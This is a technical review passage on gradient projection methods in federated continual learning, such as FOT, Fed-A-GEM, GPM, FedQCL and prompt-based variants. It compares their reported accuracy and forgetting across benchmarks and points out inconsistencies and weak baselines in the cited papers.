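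The main tests used five clients with skewed data ($\alpha = 0.3$) and the same LLaVA model. On six tasks, PRISM reached 66.3%, compared with 63.0% for Fed-Duet, the strongest rival, and 72.2% for a model trained on all tasks together. On a different sequence of ten tasks, it led 47.7% to 41.7%, with backward transfer of −2.9 points against −11.5. Each task had only one round of training, so these results hardly test whether protection holds up over repeated averaging. The paper also gives two values of backward transfer for what appears to be the same experiment, −3.6 in the main results and −2.3 in the ablation. By the −3.6 figure, a rival method forgot slightly less than PRISM.

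### Projecting the gradients of prompts

Prompt tuning trains even less of a pretrained model. Clients freeze an image transformer and learn only a few extra input vectors, called prompts, at each of its layers. *Task-Aware Prompt Gradient Projection for Parameter-Efficient Tuning Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Ke, Shi and colleagues, ICCV 2025) applies GPM's idea to these vectors. Clients in this method train and send about 0.1 million numbers, compared with 11.5 million for a full ResNet-18.

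The server can compute the protected subspace without asking clients for any activations. After each task, it uses the global model to train a generator that produces synthetic images of the old classes. The server runs these images through the network, adds the learned prompts to the activations, and computes a singular value decomposition of the result. Clients then keep only the part of the prompt gradient that lies along directions with near-zero singular values, which is equivalent to multiplying by $I - MM^\top$. Every client uses the same basis, so averaging preserves the protection, but the quality of the basis depends on the quality of the synthetic images.

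The method projects only in the deeper layers, on the reasoning that shallow layers learn features that all tasks can share. In a 12-layer network, accuracy was best when projection began at layer 6. The full method also averages the new prompts with those of the previous task, and clients train on the synthetic images as well. With CIFAR-100 in five tasks and $\alpha = 0.5$, Ke and colleagues tested the parts separately:

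| | Final average accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and synthetic images only | 64.6% | 23.5 |
| With projection | 69.1% | 21.0 |
| With prompt averaging | 70.5% | 15.4 |
| With both | 73.8% | 11.3 |

Projection adds more than three points of accuracy with or without prompt averaging, but on its own it reduces forgetting much less than averaging does. Ke and colleagues' claim that their method fully protects privacy is too strong, because the server sends every client synthetic images made to resemble the clients' data. Cha and colleagues list this as an added privacy risk.

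### Known task boundaries

All four federated methods extend their subspace when a task ends, so they require known task boundaries. If a boundary goes unnoticed, the clients train on the next task before the directions of the previous one have been recorded. Fed-A-GEM does not require known task boundaries.

Recording each task's subspace only once is also risky. A client that is offline for FOT's or FedProTIP's extraction round contributes nothing to the subspace, and if it has deleted its data by the next round, the directions that only it needed stay unprotected. Neither paper tests this. Bakman and colleagues did test FOT with each client seeing only about 60% of the tasks, and its accuracy on skewed data stayed within half a point of the original results. But no two tasks ever ran at the same time. If clients meet the tasks in different orders, as in *HERO*'s harder settings, they finish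 the same task at different times. Protecting the task's directions early would keep clients that have yet to learn it from using them, while waiting would leave the task open to overwriting on clients that have moved on.

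## How much new learning projection gives up

Projection protects old tasks by removing part of each update, and the removed part might have helped the new task. For A-GEM and Fed-A-GEM, the amount of new learning lost depends on how strongly the new task conflicts with the old ones at each step. For methods that protect whole subspaces, such as GPM and FOT, it also grows with the number of tasks, because each finished task adds directions that later updates can't use.

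### The cost of a single projected step

Let $\theta$ be the angle between the new task's gradient $g$ and the reference gradient. A-GEM changes $g$ only when $\theta$ is more than 90 degrees, and the projected gradient then has length $\|g\| \sin\theta$. To first order, the step lowers the new loss by $\eta \|g\|^2 \sin^2\theta$, compared with $\eta \|g\|^2$ without projection. Projection therefore keeps 97% of the decrease at 100 degrees, 75% at 120 degrees, and 25% at 150 degrees. In the two-weight example, the angle is 135 degrees once the conflict appears, so A-GEM keeps half the decrease. That is why it shrank $w_1$ by 5% per step when plain descent shrank it by 10%.

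A-GEM removes at most one direction per step, however many tasks the model has learned, while GPM and FOT block even components that would help both the old and new tasks. Suppose GPM protects the direction $(1, 0)$ for an old task, the new task's gradient is $(2, 1)$, and a step against this gradient would lower both losses. A-GEM uses the gradient unchanged and lowers the new task's loss by $5\eta$, while GPM keeps only $(0, 1)$ and lowers it by $\eta$.

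*TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case in which task 2 has the same labels as task 1 and the same inputs with their signs flipped. Both sets of inputs span the same subspace, so projection removes the whole of task 2's gradient and the model never learns the task. The best weights for task 2 would be the negative of task 1's weights, which would ruin performance on task 1, so the failure comes as much from sharing weights between the tasks as from projection. If the two tasks' inputs are perpendicular, projection leaves task 2's gradient unchanged.

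### A layer that runs out of room

Suppose a layer has 512 inputs and each task adds 40 directions to the protected subspace. After 12 tasks, 480 directions are protected and 32 are free. Training on the thirteenth task can change the layer's weights only along those 32, and if the protected subspace then grows to include them all, the weights can no longer change.

If a new gradient pointed in a random direction, the expected share of its squared length outside the protected subspace would equal the share of dimensions left unprotected. Projection reduces first-order progress on the new task in proportion to the squared length it removes.

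| Tasks finished | Protected directions | Free directions | Progress kept per step | Step length kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 512 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 120 | 392 | 77% | 88% |
| 6 | 240 | 272 | 53% | 73% |
| 9 | 360 | 152 | 30% | 54% |
| 12 | 480 | 32 | 6% | 25% |

After 12 tasks, each step makes a sixteenth of the progress it would make in an unprotected layer. A larger learning rate could recover some of the speed, but it would not restore the directions that projection removes.

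Real gradients are not random, and later tasks usually add fewer directions to the protected subspace than early ones, as they did under FedProTIP. The subspace then grows more slowly, but the layer may still have little room for new learning. A task adds few directions when its inputs already lie mostly inside the protected subspace. Its gradients are combinations of those inputs, so projection removes most of each gradient too.

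In their theory of FedProTIP, Cha and colleagues use a coefficient $\rho$, between 0 and 1, to measure how much descent on the current task survives projection. Apart from smaller terms, their bound on how fast the model learns that task is proportional to $1/(\rho\sqrt{E})$ for $E$ rounds, so halving $\rho$ quadruples the rounds needed for the same bound. Raising the threshold that decides how many directions to protect lowered both $\rho$ and the coefficient that measures interference with old tasks. Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 barely changed for thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, presumably because the two effects roughly cancelled.

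*SplitLoRA* (2025) optimises the size of the free subspace. It estimates the expected harm to old tasks and the expected loss of new learning for each size, and looks for the size that minimises the two together. Like the table above, the calculation assumes that the new task's update is equally likely to point in any direction, so it will underestimate the loss of new learning for a task that resembles earlier ones.

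### Why a low forgetting score can mislead

A model can have a low forgetting score because it learned little in the first place. If one model reaches 45% accuracy on every task and stays there, its forgetting score is zero. If another reaches 80% on every task and later falls to 65% on the old ones, its forgetting score is 15 points, but it is more accurate than the first model on every task at every stage.

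The diagonal of the accuracy table shows the difference, and its last entry is the accuracy on the newest task. Many papers leave the diagonal out of their main tables, but a reader can often work out a close substitute. An old task's final accuracy plus its drop equals its best accuracy. If a paper averages forgetting over all $T$ tasks, as Cha and colleagues do, then final average accuracy plus forgetting is the average best accuracy, with the newest task counted at its final value. If the paper averages over $T-1$ tasks, the reader first has to multiply the forgetting score by $(T-1)/T$.

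The table applies this to Cha and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, without task identity at test time. They compared federations of five and ten clients, with about five taking part in each round in both cases.

| | Final accuracy, 5 clients | Forgetting (points) | Average best | Final accuracy, 10 clients | Forgetting (points) | Average best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANDER | 37.6% | 10.2 | 47.8% | 26.6% | 2.2 | 28.8% |
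| FOT | 41.8% | 20.9 | 62.7% | 39.7% | 13.1 | 52.8% |
| FedProTIP, no task prediction | 48.4% | 15.6 | 64.0% | 41.3% | 10.7 | 52.0% |

All three methods forgot less with ten clients, but their final accuracy was lower. LANDER's forgetting fell from 10 points to 2 while its final accuracy dropped by 11 points, because it had learned the tasks much less well to begin with.

A high average best accuracy is not enough either. By the same calculation, unprotected FedAvg reached 78% with five clients, more than any method in the table, but its final accuracy was 15%. Without task identity, a network that assigns almost every image to the newest classes scores well on each task until the next one arrives.

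### FOT against replay and FedQCL

In *Federated Continual Learning as a Distributed Drift-Plus-Penalty Control Problem* (August 2026), Shah, Somireddy and colleagues compared FOT with replay methods and with their own method, FedQCL, which uses no projection. Their task-incremental test had five clients with mildly skewed data ($\alpha = 10$), ten rounds per task and five local passes per round. Each client stored 500 examples for replay and FedQCL, and none for FOT. DER++ is the version of dark experience replay that also trains on the stored labels. The average best is calculated from the other two figures.

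| | CIFAR-100, 5 tasks: accuracy | Forgetting (points) | Average best | Tiny ImageNet, 10 tasks: accuracy | Forgetting (points) | Average best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 29.1% | 12 | 39% | 10.1% | 20 | 28% |
| Plain replay | 37.7% | 24 | 57% | 21.0% | 23 | 42% |
| FOT | 41.2% | 1 | 42% | 28.2% | 0.1 | 28% |
| DER++ | 51.0% | 6 | 56% | 31.0% | 17 | 46% |
| FedQCL | 54.5% | 5 | 59% | 33.4% | 13 | 45% |

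FOT kept almost everything it learned, but it learned much less than the three methods with buffers. Its peak task accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 42%, while theirs was 56% to 59%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the gap was 14 points or more. On CIFAR-10, FOT's final accuracy was 72.5% and FedQCL's was 85.7%.

The short training schedule may explain some of this gap. FOT projects only at the server, which slowed its progress in the two-weight example, and ten rounds leave it little time to catch up. In their own CIFAR-100 experiments, Bakman and colleagues trained each task for 1,000 rounds, and FOT reached 66.3% on ten smaller tasks.

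The FedAvg results also look odd. FedAvg has nothing to hold back new learning, yet its tasks peaked well below those of plain replay, which is FedAvg with a buffer. Its runs may have been poorly tuned, so it is a weak baseline. The comparison also omits Fed-A-GEM and C-FLAG, although FedQCL and C-FLAG share two authors. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much new learning FOT's projection gives up than of how much projection gives up in general.

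### A queue for each past task

FedQCL borrows a technique from the control of communication networks, where a "virtual queue" keeps a running total of how far a system has exceeded a limit. Each client keeps one queue $Q_k$ for every past task $k$. After each round of local training, the client updates it:

$$Q_k \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; Q_k + \hat L_k(w) - \hat L_k(w_{\text{prev}}) - \delta\big\}$$

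Here $\hat L_k$ is the loss on the client's stored examples of task $k$, $w$ is the client's current model, $w_{\text{prev}}$ is the global model at the end of the previous task, and $\delta$ is the rise in loss that the method tolerates. In the next round, every local step follows a weighted sum of gradients:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\Big(V\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(w) + \sum_k Q_k\,\nabla \hat L_k(w)\Big)$$

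Suppose $\delta = 1$ and the loss on task 1's stored examples was 0.5 when the new task began, so the limit is 1.5. If the loss is 2.1 after the first round, it exceeds the limit by 0.6, and the queue becomes 0.6. If the loss is 1.9 after the second round, the queue grows to 1.0. If the loss then falls to 1.2, which is 0.3 under the limit, the queue shrinks to 0.7.

The queues resemble GEM's multipliers, which also give each past task its own weight. GEM recalculates its multipliers at every step, so it doesn't track small increases in an old task's loss over time, whereas a queue adds them up. FedQCL also keeps training on an old task until that task's queue is empty, so it can reverse forgetting as well as prevent it. In effect, it is replay with weights that depend on how much each task has been forgotten. Like GEM, it needs a separate gradient for every past task, so local computation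 grows with the number of tasks, but it sends no more data than FedAvg.

In the formulas, the queue for the most recently finished task starts at zero, so nothing protects that task during the first round of the next one, when clients make five full passes over their data.

The parameter $V$ sets the balance between old and new tasks. Shah and colleagues tried values from 10 to 1,000 and measured accuracy on the last task. At $V = 10$ the queues dominated and the model learned the last task poorly. On CIFAR-100, last-task accuracy peaked at $V$ between 100 and 200, while on Tiny ImageNet it rose across the whole range. Large values also left longer queues for early tasks, which means more unrepaired forgetting. In the update as printed, $V$ also multiplies the step size on the new task, so part of its effect may come from a higher learning rate.

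The tolerance $\delta$ is a second control. Values between −1 and 1 gave the best balance, and a negative value requires the old loss to fall. Shah and colleagues say a very large $\delta$ turns the method into ordinary replay, but by their formula all the queues would then stay at zero and clients would replay nothing.

They used these tests to choose $V$ separately for each benchmark (20 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 220 for Tiny ImageNet), and ran the other methods with recommended settings where they existed. Some of FedQCL's lead over DER++ may therefore come from tuning. The lead almost disappeared in the class-incremental version of CIFAR-100, where FedQCL scored 24.9% against DER++'s 24.3% with similar clients, and 14.7% against 14.0% with severe skew. Low forgetting was again misleading in the severe-skew test, where dark experience replay without the stored labels forgot only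 3 points but reached 7.6% accuracy, below FedAvg's 8.6%.

### Scaling protected directions by importance

GPM treats every protected direction as equally important, although some carry far more of the old tasks' inputs than others. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, give each direction an importance between 0 and 1,

$$\lambda_i = \frac{(\alpha + 1)\,\sigma_i}{\alpha\,\sigma_i + \sigma_{\max}},$$

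where $\sigma_i$ is the direction's singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest one, and $\alpha$ is a setting unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter. The learner keeps a fraction $1 - \lambda_i$ of the gradient along each direction. In the earlier GPM example, the two protected directions had singular values 10 and 5. With $\alpha = 1$, their importances are 1 and 0.67, so the first stays closed and a third of the gradient passes along the second. With $\alpha = 10$, only 8% passes along the second, and as $\alpha$ grows the method turns back into GPM.

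A direction's importance adds up over tasks until it reaches 1, so a direction that many tasks use closes gradually. Saha and Roy found that after 20 tasks, only 18% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier of a ResNet-18 had closed completely, and 37% in a smaller network. GPM would have closed all of them.

The tests used a single learner with known task identities. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, the method reached 76.1%, compared with 72.5% for GPM, 64.0% for A-GEM and 79.6% for training on all tasks together. On Mini-ImageNet in 20 tasks, it reached 62.8%, compared with 60.4% for GPM. Accuracy just after learning each task was about 5 points higher than GPM's on CIFAR-100 and 4 points higher on Mini-ImageNet, while accuracy on old tasks fell by only about 1 to 1.5 points by the end of training. This is direct evidence that GPM's strict rule reduces new learning and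 that most of this loss is avoidable, at least with 10 or 20 tasks and centralised data.

In the same paper, an agent that learned six Atari games in sequence with the paper's method collected 12% more total reward than one using GPM. Passing projected gradients to Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, caused catastrophic forgetting in these experiments, so Saha and Roy projected Adam's output instead. This change may also fix the optimiser problem that affects GEM and PRISM.

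### Reusing what related tasks protect

TRGP, by Lin and colleagues, keeps the protected weights frozen but rescales them for each new task. For each layer, it measures how much of the new task's gradient lies in each old task's subspace and picks the one or two old tasks with the largest share. It then learns a small matrix for the new task that rescales the frozen weights along those old tasks' directions. In the flipped-sign example, a scale of −1 would give task 2 exactly the weights it needs without changing task 1's. But each task needs its own matrices, so using the model requires knowing which task an input belongs to.

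TRGP reached higher accuracy than GPM on CIFAR-100 (74.5% versus 72.5%) and permuted MNIST (96.3% versus 93.9%), with no more forgetting. On five image datasets learned in sequence, most of the gain came from the harder ones. Saha and Roy later found that TRGP took up to 78% more training time than GPM, while their own method took up to 17% more. They also found that TRGP used up to ten times as much memory.

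*Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) is designed for the same reuse without extra parameters, and lets updates run at an oblique angle to the protected subspace. *PLATE* (2026) chooses which directions to protect from the weights of a pretrained model, without using old data. In wide layers, many neurons point in nearly the same direction, and the method assumes that these repeated directions carry the features that pretraining relied on. The protection is approximate, so the model's behaviour on old data can still drift.

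### Federated versions

Federated work on loosening projection is more recent and mostly involves small trainable additions to pretrained models. *Task Relevance-Driven Prompt Expansion for Federated Continual Learning* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes TRPE, a method where clients train prompts for a frozen image transformer and remove only a tenth of the gradient's component in the protected subspace. Adding this weak constraint raised final average accuracy by 0.2 to 2 points. The paper does not report accuracy under full projection, so the effect of loosening the projection is unclear.

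TRPE probably needs a weak constraint because the basis in its formula already includes the new task's own main directions. Removing the gradient's entire component in that basis would block the directions most needed to learn the task, much as Fed-A-GEM did when clients projected every batch.

TRPE also lets related tasks share what they have learned. A new task can start from the prompt of the most closely related old task, which added 0.5 to 5.7 points, and it trains alongside a frozen copy of another related prompt. The server judges how related two tasks are by the angle between the new task's prompt gradient and the part of that gradient outside the old task's subspace. TRPE treats a smaller angle as a closer relationship, whereas TRGP treats tasks as related when the gradient lies mostly inside the old subspace, which would give a large angle. TRPE's measure still helped, since choosing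 the related prompts at random lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 in five tasks from 88.4% to 80.1%.

*DOLFIN* (2025) keeps strict orthogonality but tries to make better use of the remaining directions. Clients freeze one of the two matrices in each LoRA adapter and train only the other. The frozen matrix spans directions outside the old tasks' gradient subspace, chosen using the new task's gradients. Each client computes its own version of the frozen matrix, and the server averages them. The average avoids the old directions only if all clients exclude the same ones, a condition FedProTIP and PRISM also depend on.

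None of these federated studies tests importance scaling in the form that worked for a single learner. The server in FOT already has the singular values needed for this scaling, so testing it there would require little extra communication.

### What strict projection offers in return

Bakman and colleagues designed FOT for clients that cannot keep old data. One of their examples is a malware detector that must learn new malware families after its clients have deleted the old samples. If such a model forgets an old task, nobody has the data to retrain it, so near-zero forgetting may justify losing some accuracy on new tasks.

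The results of Shah and colleagues partly support this argument. Among the methods that store no images, FOT was the most accurate on Tiny ImageNet, with 28.2% against 21.5% for the next best. It came second on CIFAR-100, with 41.2% against 43.6% for a method that recalibrates the classifier using synthetic features, and was slightly behind several others on CIFAR-10. It also beat plain replay with 500 stored images per client on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. DER++, which stores both images and outputs, was more accurate than FOT by 11 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on CIFAR-100 and 3 on Tiny ImageNet.

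## When projection methods help and when they do not

The benefit of projection depends heavily on the test. Dai and colleagues ran Fed-A-GEM on six combinations of benchmark and setting, with ten clients and 200 stored examples per client. The CIFAR splits used $\alpha = 0.3$, and on the digit benchmarks each client had only two of the ten digits. The table shows results for FedAvg alone, then for FedAvg with Fed-A-GEM. The average best accuracy is calculated from the other two columns, as in the previous section.

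| Benchmark | Setting | Final average accuracy | Forgetting (points) | Average best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | domain-incremental | 68.0% → 79.5% | 26.0 → 11.7 | 91.4% → 90.0% |
| Permuted MNIST | domain-incremental | 25.9% → 34.2% | 43.5 → 21.4 | 65.0% → 53.5% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | task-incremental | 70.6% → 80.8% | 15.4 → 4.5 | 82.9% → 84.4% |
| Split CIFAR-10 | class-incremental | 17.4% → 18.0% | 80.7 → 78.6 | 82.0% → 80.9% |
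| Split CIFAR-100 | task-incremental | 47.7% → 74.7% | 34.4 → 5.4 | 78.7% → 79.6% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | class-incremental | 8.8% → 17.1% | 77.7 → 67.0 | 78.7% → 77.4% |

When task identity is available at test time, Fed-A-GEM removes most of the forgetting on both CIFAR benchmarks and barely reduces new learning. Without task identity, it gains 8 points on split CIFAR-100 and less than one on split CIFAR-10, and the model still forgets nearly everything.

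On Permuted MNIST, projection halves forgetting but lowers average best accuracy by more than 11 points, so over half of the apparent improvement in retention comes from learning less. The tasks are unrelated, which may make conflicts between them stronger and cause projection to limit learning more.

The digit results differ between tables of the 2024 preprint. For example, dark experience replay with Fed-A-GEM scores 81.3% on rotated MNIST in one table and 87.1% in another, with the same buffer size. The CIFAR accuracies agree, but the paper gives FedAvg's backward transfer on task-incremental CIFAR-100 as −36.5 points and its forgetting as 34.4. Forgetting is measured from a task's best accuracy, so it can't be smaller than the loss that backward transfer measures. The two figures must therefore come from different runs.

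The abstract of the 2025 journal version repeats the preprint's claim that Fed-A-GEM raises accuracy by "up to 27%". That figure is the 27-point gain on task-incremental CIFAR-100, the largest in the table. The gain held up under four shuffled task orders, ranging from 26 to 30 points. Class-incremental accuracy in those four runs was between 12.1% and 14.9%, so the main result of 17.1% is high by comparison.

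### Why class-incremental tests are harder

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score $z_c$, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. In training, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. While clients train only on new classes, $y_c$ is 0 for every old class, so every step pushes the old classes' scores down. The new classes' scores rise, even on images of other classes.

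Suppose a network learns to classify cats and dogs, then trains on trucks and ships. It might then score a photo of a cat 2 for cat, −1 for dog, 5 for truck and 3 for ship. The network is still right if the test restricts the choice to cat or dog, but it answers truck if all four classes compete.

*Resource-Constrained Federated Continual Learning*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes the related hypothesis that large differences between classes in the size of their last-layer weights are a main cause of forgetting.

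A gradient constraint does little to correct this. The network in the example gives "cat" a probability of about 4%, for a loss of 3.2. If this photo is in the buffer, projection is meant to keep its loss from rising above 3.2, but the network still answers "truck". Replay would train on the photo directly. The loss gradient is −0.96 for the cat score and +0.84 for the truck score, so each step raises the cat score and lowers the truck score. Projection can also reduce the loss when the gradient on a batch of new data agrees with the reference gradient, but it doesn't train the network to separate cats from trucks.

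A text experiment by Dai and colleagues shows that the last layer alone can cause the collapse. They split YahooQA, a set of questions and answers on ten topics, into five tasks of two topics each. Clients froze DistilBERT, a compact language model, and trained only one linear layer on top, so the features could not change. FedAvg still scored 17.9% in the class-incremental setting, below the 20% it would get by classifying only the last two topics perfectly. It scored 80.9% in the task-incremental setting.

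Fed-A-GEM raised the class-incremental score to 30.7%. Dark experience replay, which trains on stored examples but does not use a shared gradient, reached 43.6%, and the two combined reached 54.3%.

### Larger buffers

Small buffers are not the main obstacle either. The next table gives accuracy on split CIFAR-100 for two client-side methods, without and with Fed-A-GEM's shared gradient.

| Stored examples per client | Setting | A-GEM | Dark experience replay |
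|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | class-incremental | 8.9% → 19.5% | 13.3% → 23.0% |
| 500 | class-incremental | 8.9% → 25.9% | 15.4% → 34.9% |
| 5,120 | class-incremental | 8.9% → 33.3% | 18.9% → 45.8% |
| 200 | task-incremental | 63.8% → 74.8% | 57.7% → 65.6% |
| 500 | task-incremental | 64.4% → 79.4% | 60.8% → 73.5% |
| 5,120 | task-incremental | 65.0% → 84.5% | 62.8% → 83.4% |

The benchmark has 50,000 training images, or about 5,000 per client, so the largest buffer can hold nearly all of a client's data. Even so, A-GEM on each client gains nothing from a buffer that large in the class-incremental setting. The extra examples do help with the shared gradient, probably because a larger buffer gives a reference gradient that represents more of the old data.

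On split CIFAR-10, however, A-GEM with the shared gradient reached only 20.6% with 5,120 examples, about what a network would get by classifying only the two newest classes correctly. In Buzzega and colleagues' experiments, a single learner that replayed the same number of images reached 82.5%. That learner did not have to handle skewed data across clients, but the gap is too large for memory size to explain.

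### More clients, more tasks and uneven timing

With 20 clients, the gains on split CIFAR-100 were as large as with ten. On class-incremental split CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 16.4% to 15.8%, which is well within the variation between runs. On permuted MNIST, the gain shrank from 8 points to less than one.

In larger federations, too, the gains are much bigger in the task-incremental setting than in the class-incremental one. The 22-point task-incremental gain with 50 clients came with a class-incremental gain of only 2 points. Dai and colleagues also grew a federation from 30 clients to 120, adding ten with each new task. Task-incremental accuracy rose from 49.8% to 70.6%, but class-incremental accuracy rose only from 9.3% to 10.2%, even though each client could store 2,000 examples.

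Fed-A-GEM's gains were larger with more tasks. On CIFAR-100 in the task-incremental setting, it added 19 points with five tasks and 27 with ten. On CIFAR-10, it added 2 points with two tasks and 10 with five. The team attributes this to greater forgetting over longer task sequences. That is plausible, but changing the number of tasks also changes the number of classes per task and the number of training rounds.

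In Dai and colleagues' test, every method did better when clients changed tasks at different times. In the class-incremental setting, FedAvg rose from 8.8% to 16.2%, and A-GEM with the shared gradient rose from 19.5% to 30.7%. They suggest this is because each round then covers a wider mix of data. In *HERO*, by contrast, FedAvg scored almost ten points lower when clients had different task orders. However, Dai and colleagues mainly changed the timing of tasks, while *HERO* mainly changed their order. FedAvg's score was also already near its minimum in Dai and colleagues' test, so it had little room to fall.

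The most realistic test used a driving simulator. Two simulated cars trained an object detector on their camera images for 70 rounds, and one of them drove onto a highway at round 60. FedAvg's detector then got worse. Dark experience replay kept its accuracy with or without Fed-A-GEM, and the two together performed nearly as well as a detector that kept all its past data. The test illustrates the effect, but with two clients and one change of scene it is too small to measure it reliably.

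### Adding the shared gradient to other methods

In their main experiments, Dai and colleagues compared methods with and without Fed-A-GEM in 58 cases, and accuracy was higher with Fed-A-GEM in 56. The table shows some of the comparisons on split CIFAR-100. CFeD trains the new model to match the old model's outputs on a separate public dataset. GLFC is the method of Dong and colleagues.

| Base method | Class-incremental | Task-incremental |
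|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 8.8% → 17.1% | 47.7% → 74.7% |
| GPM on each client | 8.2% → 13.3% | 54.5% → 65.5% |
| FOT | – | 68.5% → 74.1% |
| CFeD | 13.8% → 26.7% | 51.4% → 72.2% |
| GLFC | 13.2% → 13.5% | 49.8% → 49.2% |
| iCaRL | 21.8% → 27.4% | 69.9% → 72.8% |

Combining Fed-A-GEM with another projection method did not help. FOT with Fed-A-GEM was no better than FedAvg with Fed-A-GEM, and GPM with Fed-A-GEM was 9 points worse in the task-incremental setting, presumably because GPM blocked updates that Fed-A-GEM alone would have allowed.

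In the class-incremental setting, iCaRL without any shared gradient beat FedAvg with Fed-A-GEM. The gap was wider on split CIFAR-10, where iCaRL reached 28.5% and GLFC 41.4%, compared with 18.0% for FedAvg with Fed-A-GEM. Unlike Fed-A-GEM, iCaRL and GLFC need known task boundaries.

### Pretrained image models

The largest class-incremental gain came from adding Fed-A-GEM to L2P, a method that freezes a pretrained image transformer and learns a pool of prompts, from which it picks a few for each image. Accuracy rose from 28.6% to 81.9% on split CIFAR-10 and from 23.1% to 46.2% on split CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result has a standard deviation of 7.2 points over five runs, so there is clearly a gain, but its exact size is uncertain.

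L2P already scored 98.5% on task-incremental CIFAR-10 without Fed-A-GEM. Its features separated the classes within each task almost perfectly, and nearly all of its errors came from choosing the wrong task. When the pretrained features stay fixed, as they did here and in the text experiment, the shared gradient seems able to keep the classes of different tasks in balance.

Starting from a pretrained model is not enough by itself for projection to work well in class-incremental learning. When clients started from a pretrained ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, Fed-A-GEM raised task-incremental accuracy from 32.4% to 46.0%, but class-incremental accuracy only from 6.5% to 8.0%. The paper does not mention freezing the network. If clients trained all of it, later tasks could still change the features that the old classes depended on.

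L2P does not store old images, while Fed-A-GEM gives each client a buffer of 200 images, so part of the gain may come from access to old data. A control that added simple replay to L2P would show how much projection contributes, but the experiments do not include one.

### Language models and federated adapters

Most federated training of large models updates small LoRA adapters, and researchers disagree about how much these adapters forget. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) cites several studies that found strong robustness to forgetting, even after substantial adaptation, and notes that the reasons are still poorly understood. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites others that observed catastrophic forgetting with LoRA and proposed remedies.

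The structure of an adapter helps explain how both can be right. LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two small matrices, $BA$, so the layer's output on an input $x$ changes by $BAx$. If $A$ has eight rows, the output changes only when $x$ has a component along at least one of those rows. Training can damage an old task only through these few directions, but ordinary LoRA does not prevent the old task's inputs from having components along them.

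Averaging creates another difficulty. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* reports that adapters trained separately on different tasks can often be merged, for example by weighted averaging, into one that works well on all of them. A federated server may instead average the matrices $A$ and $B$ separately, which is not the same as averaging their products. If one client has $A = B = 1$ and another has $A = B = -1$, both products are 1, but the averaged matrices and their product are zero. Clients that start each round from the same adapter are unlikely to end up so far apart, but the two kinds of averaging can still give different results.

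*DOLFIN* avoids the mismatch because all clients use the same frozen $A$ and train only $B$. Averaging the $B$ matrices therefore gives the exact average of the products. Each new task also gets its own adapter while earlier adapters stay frozen, so only the new adapter can disturb an old task.

PRISM remains the most direct test of federated projection on a large model, though with only five clients and one round of training per task. Other work on such models uses different methods. *Continual Learning with Elastic Regularization and Synthetic Replay for Federated MLLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) combines synthetic replay with penalties on changing important weights. It estimates importance separately for the part that processes images, the language model and the connection between them, because the three forget differently. The paper reports better accuracy and backward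 transfer than recent baselines on two benchmarks. Without a projection method run under the same conditions, the two approaches can't be compared.

### Limited memory, computation and labels

Li and colleagues presented their resource study at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They argue that federated continual learning research has restricted access to old data but ignored the cost of training on phones and other small devices. The study limited three resources:

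- Memory, counted as the number of stored examples, whether real, generated or used to match an old model's outputs.
- Computation, counted as gradient steps. A method that trains a generator has to share its steps between the generator and the main model.
- Labels, as the share of training data that has them.

The team tested twelve methods on six datasets, three class-incremental and three domain-incremental, using more than 1,000 hours of GPU time. If a method expected to be given the task's identity at test time, the team changed it to choose among all classes instead. The table gives final accuracy. Re-Fed is a replay method that chooses which examples to store by their importance to both the client and the federation, and AF-FCL replays generated features.

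| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Digit-10 | Office-31 | Office-Caltech-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 40.9% | 25.1% | 32.9% | 80.1% | 45.8% | 50.6% |
| FedAvg with replay | 42.3% | 27.1% | 33.3% | 80.5% | 46.7% | 52.6% |
| Re-Fed | 43.4% | 27.6% | 36.0% | 84.1% | 49.5% | 55.1% |
| AF-FCL | 45.0% | 24.6% | 27.2% | 86.0% | 49.1% | 54.1% |
| FOT | 43.7% | 28.4% | 34.2% | 83.0% | 49.4% | 52.2% |
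| FedAvg, scarce resources | 10.1% | 4.9% | 16.1% | 72.0% | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| FOT, scarce resources | 8.8% | 4.9% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 8.2% | 9.9% |

With ample resources, FOT beat FedAvg on all six datasets by 1 to 4 points and performed about as well as Re-Fed. Using generated examples worked well on simple images but did worse than FedAvg on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. When all three resources were scarce, every method tested did badly, and FOT had no advantage over FedAvg.

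The separate tests are more informative. A modest buffer helped considerably, but accuracy levelled off as the buffer grew further. Stored real examples worked better than generated ones on complex datasets. When only computation was scarce, FedAvg and FOT performed best, but more elaborate methods overtook them when given enough training steps. FOT's result fits its design, which leaves the projection to the server. More labels helped most methods until about 70% of the data was labelled.

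Li and colleagues found FOT unstable on ResNet-18, which most other methods used, so they ran it on the older AlexNet. Its small lead over FedAvg therefore can't be attributed to projection alone. The lead also depends on task order. When the team reversed the order on Digit-10, FOT fell to 74.5%, slightly below FedAvg's 75.8%.

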